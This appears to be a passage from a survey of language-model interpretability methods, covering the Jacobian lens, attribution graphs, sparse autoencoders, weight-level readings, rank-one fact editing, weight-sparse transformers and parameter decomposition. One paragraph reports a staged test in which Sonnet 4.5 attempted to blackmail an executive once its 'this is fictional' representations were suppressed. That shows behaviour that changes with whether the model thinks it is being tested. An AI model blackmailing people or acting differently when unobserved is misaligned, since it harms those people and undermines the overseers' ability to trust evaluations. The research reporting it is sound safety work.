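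The team also tested whether the word directions matter more than other directions. They derived a vector for each hidden concept a second way, from average activations, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it redirected 61 percent of the answers. Swapping the outside part redirected 28 percent, and only 6 percent when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

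Another experiment gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
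| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | yes | yes |

Line breaks showed the same pattern as the last two rows. No numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet wrapped lines. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected judgements of whether a sentence is acceptable English.

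This evidence suggests that silent reasoning needs the word directions, while writing fluent, grammatical text mostly doesn't. If so, the model's internal activity is most word-like when it is doing something other than producing language. But the lens can find only concepts named by a single token, so it couldn't have found a workspace without words. The workspace study suggests that words may be the convenient format because the model can act only by producing tokens, and predicts that models able to generate images could develop a visual component.

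In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. But they note that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which a transformer largely lacks. The J-space also seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four in human working memory, although later tests suggested that the 25 amount to a few coherent ideas. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the results on an open-weight model.

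### How much the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even those describe only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. The replacement model used to build the graphs is also inexact. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement for an 18-layer model without correcting its errors, its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts.

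Attention is a larger gap, because the graphs take the attention weights from the original model as given and so can't show why a head attended where it did. In the example of opposites, the graph leaves out the step from "opposite" to "large", which works mainly by changing where heads attend.

The J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in Claude's activations. This small share carries much of the reasoning, so the percentage doesn't measure how much researchers understand, but most of the activations remain undescribed. Feature labels are another weak point. T-Tech found that automatically generated labels often missed the features' role in counting.

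A more basic worry is that the features may depend on the autoencoder used to find them. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that autoencoders of different sizes don't converge on one list of features, so there may be no correct size. Larger ones contained some features that smaller ones had missed, as well as finer versions of features the smaller ones had found. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

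In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem with whole explanations. They studied networks trained on logical functions such as "exactly one of the inputs is true", which were small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Several subnetworks reproduced the same behaviour, a single subnetwork allowed several interpretations, and more than one algorithm fitted the same network. If this happens in tiny networks, then when one graph passes its tests in Claude, other graphs may pass them too.

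One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, provided it predicts what the model will do and what interventions will change. Non-uniqueness is harmless in the line-break study, where ten overlapping features and one continuous curve both describe the character count, and Gurnee and colleagues show how to translate between them. They prefer the curve for this task because breaking it into features adds what they call a "complexity tax". Non-uniqueness is more serious when two explanations agree on every tested prompt but disagree on a new one.

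In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether autoencoder features help to detect harmful requests. Simple linear probes on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that weren't in their training data. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new kinds. The team then made research on autoencoders a lower priority.

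But researchers have to choose what a probe should detect before they train it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and the line-break study supports them. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes without looking at any features, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. So autoencoders seem more useful for discovering what to test than for detecting something already known.

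The Jacobian lens takes less computation, since it needs one matrix per layer and no trained feature dictionary. It has also had some practical use. In a staged test where Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without intervention, but in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words. Its ordinary answers would not have revealed that tendency. The lens still doesn't give a unique reading of an activation, because there are more word directions than dimensions and the same activation can be written as many different sums of them. It also doesn't show how the model relates the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight".

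### From activations back to weights

A transcoder has its own weights, trained to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLPs. When a graph shows a feature for "6 plus 9", the transcoder's encoder has computed that feature, and the neurons that perform the computation in Haiku remain unexamined. The graph also covers only one prompt. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, point out that circuits made of sparse features change with the input because different inputs activate different features. An account of the weights would have to cover untested inputs as well. The workspace study similarly shows what happens once "spider" is in the J-space but not what puts it there.

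The heads that detect the end of a line come closest to such an account. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the directions for character count and line width by the heads' $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The products showed how the heads match count to width for every line width, without depending on any particular text. They could do this only because they had already found those directions from activations.

Huang and Hahn propose a more general method, which looks for a rotation that divides the activation space into perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace holds mutually exclusive alternatives, such as "the subject is Alice" and "the subject is Bob". In five tests on known mechanisms in GPT-2, they measured how concentrated the effect of changing one piece of information was in a single subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, their method averaged 0.71 and a random division 0.21. Since the subspaces are the same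 for every input, researchers could in principle use the weights to identify which subspaces a head reads from and writes to. Huang and Hahn leave building circuits this way to future work.

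## Reading individual weight matrices

Every language model has one vector for each token in $W_E$ and another in $W_U$, so these directions don't have to be found from activations first. Early attempts to read a transformer's matrices translated them into tokens using these vectors.

### Weights as lists of words

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers that had attention heads but no MLPs. In a one-layer model of this kind, they could multiply each head's matrices out into two tables with a row and a column for every token. Leaving word order aside, the tables are

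$$W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The first table gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one. The second shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The entries of both tables have a fixed meaning, unlike single weights, because rewrites of the matrices cancel in the products.

A researcher can also predict mistakes from the tables. Suppose "in" and "at" both attend to an earlier "keep", and "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". The head then helps predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also promotes "keep in bay", because the second table doesn't depend on the current token. Reading the tables in full is impractical, however, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 each one has 2.5 billion entries. Most transformers also have MLPs, which the tables don't cover.

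An MLP's nonlinear step prevents this kind of multiplication, but the layer's formula can be regrouped by neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = b_2 + \sum_i \max(0,\; k_i \cdot x + b_{1,i})\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_2$. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the layer works like a memory, in which the "key" $k_i$ detects a kind of context and the "value" $v_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the stream. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the passages that activated each one most. Human readers found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as passages about television shows, and an average of 3.6, so most keys detected more than one pattern.

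Multiplying a value by $W_U$ gives a score for every word. In the upper layers, the top-scoring word matched the word that followed the neuron's most activating passage about 3.5 percent of the time. That is thousands of times more often than chance, but most values remain unexplained.

In 2022, Guy Dar and colleagues extended the translation to all the matrices of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and about 350 million parameters. They also used the shared vocabulary to carry a trained classifier's weights over to a different pretrained model, which then worked as a classifier without further training. Beren Millidge and Sid Black worked on the same GPT-2 model that year, but first split each matrix by singular value decomposition:

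$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\, r_i^\top$$

Each term measures how far the input points along $r_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and outputs that multiple of $u_i$. When Millidge and Black translated these directions into tokens, many gave lists of words with a common theme.

This method's weakness is that the $r_i$ must be perpendicular to each other, as must the $u_i$, while a network's features often overlap. Suppose a matrix writes a "French" direction when it detects $a$ and a perpendicular "law" direction when it detects $b$, where $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. The decomposition's first term instead writes French plus law with a strength of 1.26, and its second writes French minus law with a strength of 0.63, so a reader gets a list that mixes French words with legal ones.

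Translating a matrix into tokens also shows only its direct effect on the output. An early neuron may write something that only later layers use, in which case its list of words would be meaningless.

### Addition on a circle

The most complete reading of a transformer's weights concerns a tiny one that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so that 70 + 60 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model with one layer, 128-entry vectors, four attention heads and 512 neurons, or about 227,000 weights in all. They worked out that it adds $a$ and $b$ by turning them into angles:

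1. The embedding matrix places both numbers on several circles, at the angles $\alpha = 2\pi k a/113$ and $\beta = 2\pi k b/113$, and represents each point by its cosine and sine. The network mainly uses five values of $k$, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers approximately multiply these values together, which adds the angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

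$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output matrices turn the sum back by that answer's angle, $\gamma = 2\pi k c/113$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

4. The network adds up the results for the five values of $k$, and the correct answer gets the highest score.

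One circle would not be enough because, with $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. If all five circles count equally, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

Much of the evidence comes directly from the weights. The product $W_U W_2$, which turns neuron activations into scores, has 113 rows and 512 columns. Nanda and colleagues reproduced it from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, with an error below 0.55 percent of the matrix's norm. Removing the five frequencies reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the network's scores with the sum of cosines that their account predicts, the test loss fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

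This success depended on a task with a known formula and only 12,769 possible inputs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even on this task, different training settings led to different circuits. Rotation also appears beyond toy models, in Haiku's line-break heads, which compare quantities by turning a curve.

### Editing a fact into a matrix

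If MLP layers store facts, it should be possible to rewrite one. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues did so in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they averaged the neuron activations of one MLP layer at the end of the name "Eiffel Tower" over several texts. Call this pattern $a$. They then searched for an output vector $v$ that would make the model continue with "Rome", and changed $W_2$ so that it turns $a$ into $v$:

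$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{(v - W_2 a)\,(C^{-1}a)^\top}{a^\top C^{-1} a}$$

The matrix $C$ records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, and using it keeps the change in output for other patterns small. Multiplying $W_2'$ by $a$ gives exactly $v$. The edit is called a rank-one update because every column of the added matrix is a multiple of the vector $v - W_2 a$.

Take a toy case in which $W_2$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, $a = (1, 0)$ and the new output is $v = (0, 1)$. Then

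$$W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The perpendicular pattern $(0, 1)$ still produces $(0, 1)$. But the overlapping pattern $(0.6, 0.8)$ now produces $(0, 1.4)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$, so an edit to one subject can also change the outputs for similar subjects.

A successful edit doesn't show that the matrix held the old fact. If a network multiplies an input by one matrix and then by another, an editor can change the final answer by altering either. Any vector that produces "Rome" also satisfies the search for $v$, whatever the layer did before. Meng and colleagues had chosen the layer by scrambling the subject's name and finding which activations, when restored, brought back the right answer. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on GPT-J and found that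 a layer's result in such tests barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Editing shows that a matrix can control an answer, but mapping where facts are stored requires other evidence.

### Layers without a switch

ReLU is a large part of what makes an MLP hard to read, because it makes the layer's effective matrix depend on the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced the usual layer with one that multiplies two linear results together, entry by entry:

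$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

If $w$ and $v$ are matching rows of $W$ and $V$, the corresponding neuron outputs $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$, which equals $x^\top (w v^\top) x$. The matrix $w v^\top$ shows how each pair of coordinates of $x$ interacts, and it is the same for every $x$. The earlier toy layer for the distance between two numbers needed two matrices, while a bilinear neuron with $w = v = (1, -1)$ computes the squared distance with one.

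To explain a chosen output direction, a researcher adds up the neurons' matrices, weighted by their effect on that direction, and makes the total $Q$ symmetric. Its eigenvectors $e_i$ then split the output exactly into separate squares:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (e_i \cdot x)^2$$

For example, a layer that multiplies two features computes

$$x_1 x_2 = \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}\right)^2$$

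If only one feature is active, the squares are equal and cancel. If both are active with the same strength, only the first square remains. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. Its inputs were a negation such as "not" and a feature that promotes negative words such as "bad". When both were present, the layer promoted positive words such as "good" instead. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with the output feature's strength when that feature was active.

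They had picked this example for its clarity, but the approximation also worked fairly well elsewhere. In models with 6, 12 and 16 layers, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75 for most features, again counting only cases where the feature was active.

In a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the weights alone were enough to design patterns that made it misread images. For language models, the method still needed sparse autoencoders to supply the features, and those require activations from text. It also describes one MLP layer at a time and leaves out attention. Bilinear models reached the same loss as ordinary ones with the same training time and were only slightly worse with the same amount of data.

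### Transformers with most weights at zero

A more drastic approach is to train a model whose matrices are almost all zeros. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models at OpenAI. They were small GPT-style models of Python code, most with eight layers and a 2,048-entry residual stream. After each training step, the program keeps the largest entries of every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer entries, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The zeros also make the stream's individual coordinates meaningful, because rotating the stream would replace the zeros with nonzero weights.

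The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. The circuits consisted of single neurons and single entries of the vectors that the layers read and write. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

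One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, using only 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

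Another circuit detects whether a list is nested, and so needs two closing brackets, by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2 and register as nested, but two among 40 tokens average 0.05 and don't. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the whole model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed on them.

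Making a model sparser lowers its performance, but widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both performance and readability. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Even in these small models, explaining three circuits by hand took about a day's work each, and large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

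To connect the method to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the "quotation mark type" signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This suggests that the two models share some structure, but the researchers call the result preliminary.

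### Readable but possibly wrong

A small circuit may give the right answers even if the full model doesn't use it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on two-layer models trained on children's stories, with between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as in the original work, but the search also found circuits that couldn't be faithful to the full model.

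One test counted "when" as the correct next word after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" as correct if the name was male. No sensible model of English has learned this rule, yet a circuit of about 30 parts followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. In that circuit, one head spread its attention evenly, although in the full model it concentrated on the name. Some parts changed function, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

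The most practical problem appeared with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The circuit search used only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching it to Leo or by picking the gender opposite to Mia's. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on picking the opposite gender. Many of the 77 circuits that passed the original test were almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences.

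Removing many parts at once can give a misleading picture of which ones the model uses. If five parts contribute 1, 2, −2, 3 and −3 to a score, deleting the last four leaves the total unchanged, although all of them were active. Normalisation can also amplify a weak signal once larger ones are removed. Drori set deleted parts to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. He concludes that the search method is flawed, but does not conclude the same about sparse training.

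Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard of faithfulness. They had also checked that deleting a circuit ruins the full model's performance. This shows that the parts matter, but they could still play a different role in the full model than in the isolated circuit. Their prediction about long lists is better evidence because they tested it on the full model. Similarly, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that 14 of 15 circuits in a story-writing model reproduced at least 95 percent of its behaviour with 50 neurons or fewer, but its finding that reversing a "hunger" neuron made the word "eat" less likely is stronger evidence.

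### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without searching for circuits. They set only one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

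To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If zeroing the weight everywhere raises the loss by $\Delta$, and a rise of $\Delta_f$ remains after this partial repair, the rule's recovery is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta}$$

A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 percent. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens. For the "import" rule, restoring the weight where the rule applied undid all the damage, and restoring it elsewhere undid none. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights in the MLP layers that had a passing rule.

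| Model | Share of zeros | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | about 99% | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model, two layers | about 98% | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense story model, two layers | none | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense, 70 million parameters | none | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

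The last column matters most because a rule can pass once by luck. Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, although about a quarter of those with the largest effects passed. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the rates by as much as 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

Passing means only that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what the weight computes or how it works with others. Most of the rules refer to a single token or its immediate neighbours, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their rule language can't express concepts such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights that fail may still have a clear but more abstract role. The near-zero rates for dense models fit the earlier point that their coordinates are largely arbitrary. A readable piece of such a model is more likely to be a combination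 of many entries, which is what researchers look for in parameter decomposition.

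## Decomposing all the weights of a model

Parameter decomposition writes a trained model's matrices as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. The parts are pieces of the model's own weights, unlike a transcoder's features, which belong to a separate network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the method to every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model. They acknowledge that weights may seem like "large inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers", and propose to make them readable by finding the right parts.

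### Many ways to split a matrix

The simplest possible piece is a rank-one matrix $u v^\top$, which reads its input along $v$ and writes along $u$, like one term of a singular value decomposition. Any matrix is a sum of such pieces, but there are many ways to choose them. Even the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, has at least these two splits:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

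The first split runs along the axes and the second along the diagonals. Nothing in the matrix makes either one preferable, and singular value decomposition doesn't determine which to use because all the strengths $\sigma_i$ equal 1.

The inputs can show which split to use, however. Suppose the matrix only receives vectors like $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. With the axis split, one part produces the whole output for each input and the other outputs zero. The diagonal split needs both parts, because they turn $(3, 0)$ into $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -1.5)$. If the inputs were $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ instead, the diagonal split would need only one part for each. A researcher who wants to find the parts the model uses therefore has to run it on text.

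Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each component was a full set of weights for the network, so each one took as much memory as the model itself. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition replaced these with rank-one parts of single matrices, and identified which parts matter by weakening the others at random. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) say in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that this made harder toy models tractable. Bushnaq and colleagues then developed adversarial parameter decomposition, which searches for the most damaging ways to weaken the other parts. It was the first version to decompose a whole language model.

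### How the adversarial method works

The method trains the parts by gradient descent while the original model stays fixed:

1. Write each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a remainder, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$. There can be more parts than rows or columns, because a model with superposition may have more mechanisms than dimensions.
2. Give each part a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 0 means that the model should be able to do without the part there, and 1 means that it can't. A second network, trained alongside the parts, predicts these values from the model's activations. The remainder always gets 0.
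3. Multiply each part by a mask $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. An importance of 1 forces the mask to be 1, and an importance of 0 allows any mask. With an importance of 0.4, the mask lies between 0.4 and 1.
4. Run the model with the masked parts and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones. Training adjusts the parts and the importance network to make this divergence small.

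The masks can remove any combination of unimportant parts, wholly or partly. This avoids the problem with the circuits of weight-sparse models, where contributions of 2, −2, 3 and −3 appeared removable because they cancelled. Here a mask can remove the 2 and keep the −2, which changes the output, so both parts count as important.

Partial masks also rule out decompositions that score perfectly but reveal nothing about the network. Without them, one could invent a part for every training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and mark it as the only important one. With partial masks, the parts invented for other texts would stay partly switched on, so the output would no longer match the model's.

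Nobody can test every combination of masks, and random masks are too weak a test. Suppose 100 unimportant parts each change some score by 0.1, with half raising it and half lowering it. If the $r_c$ are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.3. Keeping all the parts that raise the score and removing all those that lower it moves the score by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, a search could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random. So they added a second optimiser that adjusts the $r_c$ by gradient ascent during training to do as much damage as possible.

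The full training loss has five terms:

- The adversarial reconstruction loss is the divergence under the most damaging masks found.
- The stochastic reconstruction loss is the divergence under random masks. It keeps training from stalling early and from neglecting average cases.
- The importance loss penalises every part that gets a high importance, so that few are needed at each position.
- The frequency loss penalises parts that matter often.
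- The remainder loss keeps $\Delta$ small, so that the parts nearly add up to the original matrices.

The frequency loss discourages a single rank-one part from doing two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw parts that did one thing when the input pointed along $v$ and another when it pointed the opposite way. The loss therefore grows slightly faster than a part's use. A part that matters at 16,384 of the 32,768 positions in a batch adds about 14 units of loss per use, while two parts that each cover half of those positions add about 13, so splitting the jobs lowers the loss.

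Judging by its layer sizes, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model. The method therefore uses a much larger network, which nobody has to understand, to explain a small one, but the parts it produces are only pieces of the language model's original matrices.

### A four-layer model in 9,972 parts

The language model has four layers and 67 million weights, and was trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the embedding matrix, whose rows already correspond to known tokens. That matrix also serves as the unembedding and holds more than half of the model's weights.

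They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 percent, mattered at any one token position. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks and without the remainder. For each loss, the last column gives the share of pretraining compute after which the original model had reached the same loss.

| Parts used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
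|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which takes the perplexity from 15 to 19, is more significant than it looks. Loss falls quickly at the start of pretraining and then very slowly, so most of the computing time goes into the last few tenths. With only the parts labelled important, the model predicts about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. Much of what it learned later must depend on parts that the method treats as dispensable. Other methods may do no better. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other report of this measure, where the figure was 10 percent when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million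 features replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

The adversarial test, which searches for damaging masks that weaken only the supposedly unimportant parts, gave a more worrying result. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most 10.8, so weakening these parts can make the model far worse than blind guessing.

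Some of this damage may be weak evidence against the decomposition. In the example with 100 parts, each part is negligible, and only a finely tuned choice of masks makes their effects add up. Superposition produces faint interference of this kind, so a method that required complete robustness would reject sensible decompositions. To make such tuning harder, the researchers use the same $r_c$ for every text in a test batch. They still think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

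Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness so that they can combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the model's output on one text, and another set for its output on a second text, the two sets together should account for its output on both. Researchers could then build an account of the whole model from explanations of single prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness this requires, or whether their decomposition has enough.

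### Attention across several heads

Unlike Haiku's attribution graphs, which take the attention weights as given, parameter decomposition applies to the matrices that produce those weights. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both sums of rank-one parts, the score between a current vector $x$ and an earlier vector $y$ becomes a sum over pairs of parts. Leaving out position encoding, it is

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x)\,(u_c \cdot u_{c'})\,(v_{c'} \cdot y)$$

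where $c$ runs over the query parts and $c'$ over the key parts. The outer factors depend on the text, while the middle one depends only on the weights and shows how well the two parts fit together. The second layer of the model has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, which makes 720 pairs.

One of these pairs is active almost everywhere and directs attention to the last few tokens. It spans several heads, although researchers usually attribute this job to a single "previous-token head", and one head in the model does do it most clearly. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it. Removing any other query part made no noticeable difference.

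Another query part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" came before. It pairs with two key parts, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", which often introduce different kinds of text from "she is". The detector is crude, and a verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

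### The princess and her crown

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts responsible in two ways. They first kept as few parts as possible while requiring a good prediction with everything else removed. Only six parts remained, in two short chains:

- Two parts in the first MLP pick up that "princess" is female, and two parts in the last attention layer carry this to the position of "lost". Removing the last part of this chain from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".
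- Two parts in the third MLP detect the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun.

This circuit is small and easy to follow, but it gives "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than the full model does. That is a warning sign, because a faithful circuit should also include the parts of the model that lower this probability. When an adversarial search switched some of the removed parts back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

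They then repeated the search with adversarial masks from the start and got a circuit of 150 parts. Under such masks it still gives "her" a probability of 0.443, so it is much more robust than the six-part circuit, though not complete. The six parts can produce the right word, but they don't suppress the other words that the rest of the network would promote. Drori had already found small circuits that misrepresent their models, even in networks built to be readable. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, because most of it removed everything outside the circuit at once.

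The circuit for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 parts, 95 of which are also in the princess circuit. It lacks the parts that carry femaleness. In the small version of the prince circuit, the parts that replace them respond to both sexes, though more often to male contexts. Running that small circuit on the princess sentence gives "his". The model therefore seems to predict "his" unless something signals a woman.

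Nobody has read all 150 parts. The arrows between them are gradients, which measure how strongly one part influenced another on this one prompt. They leave out the function that connects the parts, so the graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. Researchers would also have to describe how parts combine inside the MLP's nonlinear function, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

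### An edit and a comparison

If a part has one function, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part in the third MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They kept its reading direction $v$ and replaced its writing direction $u$ with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit is a rank-one change to a matrix, like those by Meng and colleagues, but they used the decomposition to find where to edit and took the new direction from the unembedding matrix.

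The hand edit worked, but a small correction to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, made "o" as likely while disturbing other text less. When trained on only 10 examples, the correction disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but unrelated text more. The researchers had also chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have parts devoted to them. The edit is therefore better evidence that this part's label is accurate than that decomposition is a good way to edit models.

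They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active elements, the parts raised the loss less than transcoders did under three ways of counting elements. The parts had an advantage, though, because they had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained in the usual way, to imitate one layer at a time.

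When the researchers also trained transcoders on the final output, the advantage disappeared, but the inputs to later transcoders now made a difference. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss under each condition, which was smallest when the training and test conditions matched.

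| Replacement for the MLPs | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Rank-one parts | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

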